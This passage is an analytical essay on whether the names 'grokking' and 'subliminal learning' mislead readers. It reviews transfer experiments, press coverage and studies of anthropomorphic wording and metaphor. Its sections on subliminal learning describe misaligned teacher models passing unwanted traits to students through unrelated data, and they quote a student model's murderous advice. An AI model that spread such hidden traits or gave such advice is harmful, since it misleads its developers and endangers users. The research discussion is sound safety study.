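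Both groups failed to get transfer when they trained all the weights with Adam. But Tang and colleagues cite two other studies that got transfer by training all the weights, one with a steered teacher and one with far more data. LoRA clearly makes transfer easier to produce, but it does not account for every case.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers plain gradient steps and not Adam. Adam usually works in language models, where plain gradient descent is harder to get working. Suppose a model has a single output that rises at a rate of 1 with each of two weights, and training changed the teacher's weights by (2, −1). The student's plain gradient step is proportional to (1, 1), and its dot product with the teacher's change is 2 − 1 = 1. If Adam cuts the first weight's step to a fifth because of that weight's past gradients, the step becomes (0.2, 1) and the dot product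 is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. So Adam can move a student away from its teacher even when they share an initialization.

### In what sense transfer depends on a shared start

If the student and teacher share an initialization, a small, plain gradient step on the teacher's full outputs won't move the student away from the teacher. But a shared initialization doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect, as the early Pythia versions show. In longer and more realistic training, starting from the same pretrained model usually helps a great deal when the data are numbers, and in many experiments it determined whether the trait transferred at all.

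However, the teacher and student don't have to share an initialization. Tang and colleagues found transfer in every condition they tested, and they counted it against a strict standard, so their results are hard to dismiss. Training a student on numbers from a different base model makes transfer of an unwanted trait less likely and probably weaker, but doesn't rule it out. Using a different base model offers even less protection when the student trains on ordinary text or full probabilities.

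## Whether the two names mislead

Researchers now know enough about both effects to ask whether the names mislead people about them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a similar worry in 1976, when he complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs labels such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He advised any researcher who had called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether it still seemed to implement any part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's term for such labels, "wishful mnemonics", and his warning that they mislead the researcher most of all.

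Lipton and Steinhardt extend the complaint to technical terms in machine learning, such as "curiosity" and "fear" for training techniques and "reading comprehension" for a task. They don't want to ban such language, because a properly qualified comparison can be a useful source of ideas. They praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its long comparison of the technique with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

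As an argument, the complaint goes like this:

1. The name has a connotation from its everyday use.
2. Readers accept the connotation, although nobody has argued for it.
3. The mechanism lacks the property that the connotation implies.
4. So readers come to believe something false.

"Subliminal" implies a threshold of awareness, but the mechanism has nothing corresponding to one. "Grokking" is a less clear case because, although the networks lack the complete understanding the word implies, those that learn modular addition do find a rule that works for the whole addition table. Either name misleads only if readers accept its connotation, and examining networks cannot show whether they do.

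Mitchell offers some anecdotal evidence that borrowed names mislead. Researchers named several tests of language models after the skills they hoped to measure, such as reading comprehension. When models outscored people on these tests, one headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The headline closely followed the test's name, though the comparison with human scores must also have contributed to it.

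### How journalists described the two results

Communications of the ACM writes that the network "suddenly had a lightbulb moment", and quotes a researcher who compares grokking to the 10,000 hours of practice people supposedly need to become experts. Quanta Magazine writes that the network seemed to develop an understanding of the problem, and that it had "grokked and become the solution".

Only some of this comes from the name. "Become the solution" is Heinlein's definition applied to a network, and no journalist would have written it if the phenomenon had been called "delayed generalization". The lightbulb fits the test curve better than it fits Heinlein's word, since his Martians may need a thousand years to grok something. A journalist might well have thought of it under a duller name too. The Quanta article also corrects the impression further down, by quoting Neel Nanda's remark that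 things that seem sudden can be gradual under the surface, but readers who stop after the opening paragraphs will miss this.

The coverage of subliminal learning is more alarming. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* opens with language models "secretly teaching each other unwanted habits". The headline quotes a student model's answer to someone who had had enough of her husband. VentureBeat is calmer, but it applies the term to the hidden traits rather than the process that transmits them. It explains that the effect can happen by accident in ordinary development, without an attacker, which contradicts the popular idea that someone must plant a subliminal message.

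Several things besides the name could have produced the impression of secrecy. The paper's change of title gives a rough way to separate the name's effect from theirs. VentureBeat covered the earlier version. The press release for the Nature version, published by Nature Asia, has a headline about traits that "leak" through "hidden signals", and uses "subliminal learning" only in the body, with a definition. Live Science covered the same version and still wrote that the models teach "secretly", so the impression of secrecy remained after the name left the title. This isn't a clean test, because the Nature abstract kept the phrase "subliminal learning" and journalists could also find it in the earlier coverage.

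"Hidden signals" probably suggests a message at least as strongly as "subliminal" does, since people usually think of a signal as something somebody sends. The phrase is accurate in the statistical sense for the owl experiment, where the lists carry a trace of the teacher's prompt. But a reader who doesn't know that sense will probably imagine a code.

The owl makes the result easy to remember and gives the model a taste, which sounds like something only a creature with feelings could have. The misaligned teacher supplied the murder and the talk of eliminating humanity. Live Science also quotes Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, comparing the student model to people who take a class in underwater basket weaving and come out addicted to alcohol and gambling, like their professor. This conveys how surprising the result is. However, the people in the class are not copies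 of the professor, so the analogy leaves out the condition under which transfer is strongest. (The article does mention it elsewhere.)

The false belief with the most practical importance is that giving teacher and student different base models completely prevents subliminal learning. This belief came from the early results, not from the name. VentureBeat reported that the effect fails when the base models differ, and quoted Alex Cloud's suggestion that using two different ones might be enough to prevent it. Tang and colleagues later found that transfer between different models was weaker but still occurred.

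Journalists also tend to describe machines in human terms whatever researchers call their findings. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured this by hiding words such as "model" or "algorithm" in a sentence and having a language model guess which pronoun belonged there. The score is

score = ln(probability of "he", "she" and similar words / probability of "it" and similar words)

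A score of 0 means that a human pronoun and a non-human pronoun are equally likely for the thing in the sentence. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, so a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. Cheng and colleagues compared about 600,000 abstracts with 13,719 news headlines that cited papers from the same collection, and the headlines scored much higher. Headlines are less formal than abstracts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a paper with a plain title could easily get a headline about machines that think.

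### Whether human-like wording changes people's views

The coverage doesn't show what readers came to believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested readers directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They prepared packets of seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, each in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one packet.

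The wording had little or no effect on the views of the 718 people who read these packets. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Their views changed substantially, and they described AI in more human terms afterwards. The questionnaire could therefore detect changes in people's views, and the content of the articles mattered much more than whether they used human-like words.

This is good evidence about opinions, but it doesn't quite test the premise. Hou and colleagues asked who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Someone could come to believe that a network understands addition without changing any of these answers. Hou and colleagues also do not rule out that repeated exposure over months has an effect that one session does not.

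*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on trust. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two recommendation systems or two drones, and described one product in each pair in human terms and the other in technical terms. The 954 participants chose which product in each pair they would trust more, or which would give its users better output. Overall, they did not favor the products described in human terms.

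Inie and colleagues distinguished several kinds of human-like wording. The kind relevant to "grok" credits a product with thinking, using words such as "know" or "believe". In the first of their two studies, participants trusted the product described this way in 363 of 642 choices (57%, summed from the paper's counts), where no preference would give 50%. But this study used thinking words only for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and the figure ranged from 54% to 64% for individual products. Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product and wording matters more than human-like wording itself.

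### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have better evidence on whether a single word can influence reasoning, though on a different subject. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave Americans a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. The report called crime a beast for half the participants and a virus for the other half. The researchers then asked what the city should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and reform, such as better schools.

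Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with a reanalysis and two new experiments. The table gives the share of answers that favored enforcement.

| Experiment | Beast | Virus |
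|---|---|---|
| 2011: metaphor with matching verbs | 74% | 56% |
| 2011: metaphor in one word, at the start | 71% | 54% |
| 2011: word shown beforehand, not in the report | 64% | 65% |
| 2011: choosing what to investigate, metaphor at the start | 40% | 22% |
| 2011: choosing what to investigate, metaphor at the end | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues: largest experiment, first choice of policy | 53% | 55% |
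| 2015: choosing between two policies | 61% | 53% |

If the 2011 results are right, they give reason to worry about suggestive names. A single word shifted the answers by 17 percentage points when it came at the start of the report, much as a name comes first in a title. The word had no effect when readers merely saw it before the report, so the effect depended on applying it to crime. Hardly anyone noticed the influence. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants in the first experiment which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% cited the metaphor, and most cited the crime statistics. In later experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it.

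Steen and colleagues suspected that other phrases in the report had contributed to the effect, since a city whose "defense systems have weakened" could be facing either a beast or a virus. They wrote versions without such phrases, and versions that called crime simply a "problem". None of these changes made a difference, even with 1,026 participants. In the two experiments that asked for people's preferences beforehand, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

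The reply from Thibodeau and Boroditsky depends mostly on how they classified neighborhood watch programs, one of the five policies that participants could choose from. In 2011 people rated this policy as slightly closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated it as closer to reform. Counting it as reform produced an effect of about 5 points in the expected direction, both in the data from Steen and colleagues and in a new experiment. Counting it as enforcement reversed the pooled effect. The new ratings support the change, but an effect that depends on how researchers classify one answer is not very solid.

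Their experiment with only two policies avoids this problem. The difference there was about 8 points among 521 people, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), with 115 participants, adds little. They found the effect only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally and tested for a difference in one direction. When they included the mixed answers, as in the original study, the difference was no longer significant. They still call it a successful replication, which seems generous.

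Metaphors probably influence people's reasoning, but much less than the 2011 figures suggest. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing and concluded that its effects are powerful but "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. An effect measured on crime could be larger or smaller when the subject is neural networks. Most people already have opinions about crime, whereas someone reading about grokking for the first time may know only its name. But that reader has less reason to form any lasting belief about it.

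### The reply that experts know better

Mitchell considers the defense that words like "understand" are just shorthand whose meaning specialists know. She answers that the shorthand can still mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously affect how even experts think about their systems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a similar point about experts who assume what is in dispute by using words for mental states. They also note that grammar can add to the impression, because an active verb such as "says" presents its subject as an agent. In the same way, "the network grokked addition" presents the network as the one who understands.

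Specialists, though, do not seem to have been misled much by these two names. About a year after the first paper on grokking, Nanda and colleagues had shown that the circuit forms long before the jump in accuracy, so researchers did look for gradual change despite the word "suddenly". Philosophers have openly debated whether the networks understand anything, and some conclude that they do, but they argue for that conclusion rather than inferring it from the name.

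Researchers also searched the teachers' numbers for a message and reported finding none that a reader could recognize. Several of their papers have titles of the form "subliminal learning is X", where X is, for example, non-semantic distillation, steering vector distillation or a LoRA artifact. In these titles, the name only identifies the effect being studied, and the authors' claim about it follows.

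### Names that don't describe anything

A name can work well without describing what it names. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann took the spelling of "quark" from James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The name misleads nobody about particles, because it had no earlier meaning that readers might take literally.

How well this defends "grokking" depends on the reader. For someone who has never seen the word, it has about as little prior meaning as "quark" and must be learned from its definition. Programmers and science-fiction readers already know it as a word for understanding, and journalists tend to explain it to everyone else by quoting Heinlein, so those readers learn the connotation too.

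The defense is much weaker for "subliminal". Nearly every adult has heard the word, usually in connection with advertising. Psychologists had also already used the whole phrase "subliminal learning", so a student who searches for it will find two unrelated bodies of research, a problem that "quark" did not cause.

### Whether a memorable name helps research

Another defense is that a good name draws researchers to a problem, as grokking has. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, discuss it with two other named puzzles. "Double descent" is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. The "lottery ticket hypothesis" holds that a large network contains a small one that would do as well if trained alone. By June 2025, other works had cited the three original papers 7,272 times, and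 389 papers accepted at three major conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of the three phrases.

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that all this attention to grokking is useful. They argue that it hardly ever appears in practice outside small algorithmic datasets, unless researchers induce it with unusually large starting weights. They also argue that many papers offer explanations that fit only one puzzle. To mock such explanations, they invented one. They rounded a network's weights, counted how many were prime numbers, and showed that the count followed test accuracy through grokking. This explanation is useless because it predicts nothing about any other network.

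They criticize research habits and don't blame the names. But a name may encourage those habits, because an effect with its own name seems to need its own explanation. Grokking occurs in such different models that a search for a single cause was probably bound to fail.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still think such puzzles are worth studying because the experiments are cheap, require little insider knowledge, and are simple enough to analyze mathematically. The puzzles can also expose mistakes in general theories. For example, work on grokking led Prieto and colleagues to a more stable way of calculating probabilities, and Nanda and colleagues' work suggests that when a score jumps, researchers should look for a better measure of what was improving before the jump.

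This is a reasonable case for studying grokking, but it doesn't require a suggestive name. The term "double descent" describes the shape of a curve and doesn't refer to minds, yet it became famous anyway. The charge of irrelevance applies less to subliminal learning, because developers routinely train models on text that other models wrote. Even a study that explains only this effect could have practical value.

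### How both words have stretched

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that researchers apply the definition of grokking loosely and tend to consider a run more typical of grokking when the delay is longer, training accuracy is closer to perfect, and the jump is more abrupt.

Some uses of "grokking" are much broader. Communications of the ACM reports on image classifiers that showed no grokking on ordinary test images. Their accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to confuse a network, did rise late in training. The researchers called this grokking too, and the article concludes that grokking "seems to be widespread". Jeffares and van der Schaar write that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Both statements can be true because they are about different effects, but a reader of both articles will think one of the statements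 must be wrong.

"Grokking" has also acquired opposites. Varma and colleagues use "ungrokking", and other researchers use "anti-grokking" for a late collapse of test accuracy while training accuracy stays perfect. Both words would be strange if "grok" still meant complete understanding, but they make sense as names for changes in a curve. Specialists who use them evidently no longer think of Heinlein's meaning, which supports the defense that, at least among specialists, the word now works more or less like "quark".

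The term "subliminal learning" has also broadened. Amjith and colleagues extended it across modalities, from numbers to images. Long and Paulo's experiment had no teacher, so it falls outside the original definition. Other experiments use full probabilities or filtered prose, which are not entirely unrelated to the trait.

The broad use of "subliminal learning" can cause confusion. How much a shared initialization matters differs between lists of numbers and full probabilities, so careful researchers can give different answers when asked about "subliminal learning" in general.

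Lipton and Steinhardt describe how "deconvolution" acquired a second meaning. In mathematics it means reversing an operation called convolution, but deep learning researchers began using it for a different operation. In later papers the word may have either meaning, and at least one paper uses "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to try to be clear.

### Plainer names

McDermott's G0034 would mislead nobody, but nobody would remember it either. Several other names are more practical.

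| Name | What it gets right | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed generalization | Describes the curve and makes no claim about understanding | Has no convenient verb; doesn't cover every later use of "grokking" |
| Circuit formation and cleanup | Describes what happens in modular addition | Excludes models that grok without forming a circuit |
| Trait transfer through unrelated data | States what the experimenters observed | Is long; doesn't mention the importance of a shared model |
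| Transmission through hidden signals | Is easy to understand; fits data that carry a trace of a prompt | Suggests a code and a sender |
| Non-semantic distillation | Makes clear that the data's meaning isn't the carrier | Requires knowing what distillation is; excludes associations that many models share |
| Steering vector distillation | Names a mechanism with good experimental support | Covers only part of the effect in some models |

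In a young field, a name that describes an observation lasts longer than one that describes a mechanism, because the observation stays the same when the explanation changes. If researchers had renamed grokking after weight decay in 2023, the name would now be misleading, since grokking can happen without weight decay.

"Delayed generalization" therefore leaves out very little. A writer can introduce grokking with that phrase and then use the shorter word, as many papers already do. Dropping "grokking" altogether would make existing papers harder to find and confuse readers who know the old name, which is the problem that Lipton and Steinhardt describe.

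"Subliminal learning" is harder to replace, because the accurate description is long and the short alternatives imply either a particular mechanism or a message. The title in Nature comes close to a good solution. It accurately describes the finding that language models transmit behavioral traits, but its phrase "through hidden signals in data" also suggests a message. "Through unrelated data" would have been plainer and just as surprising.
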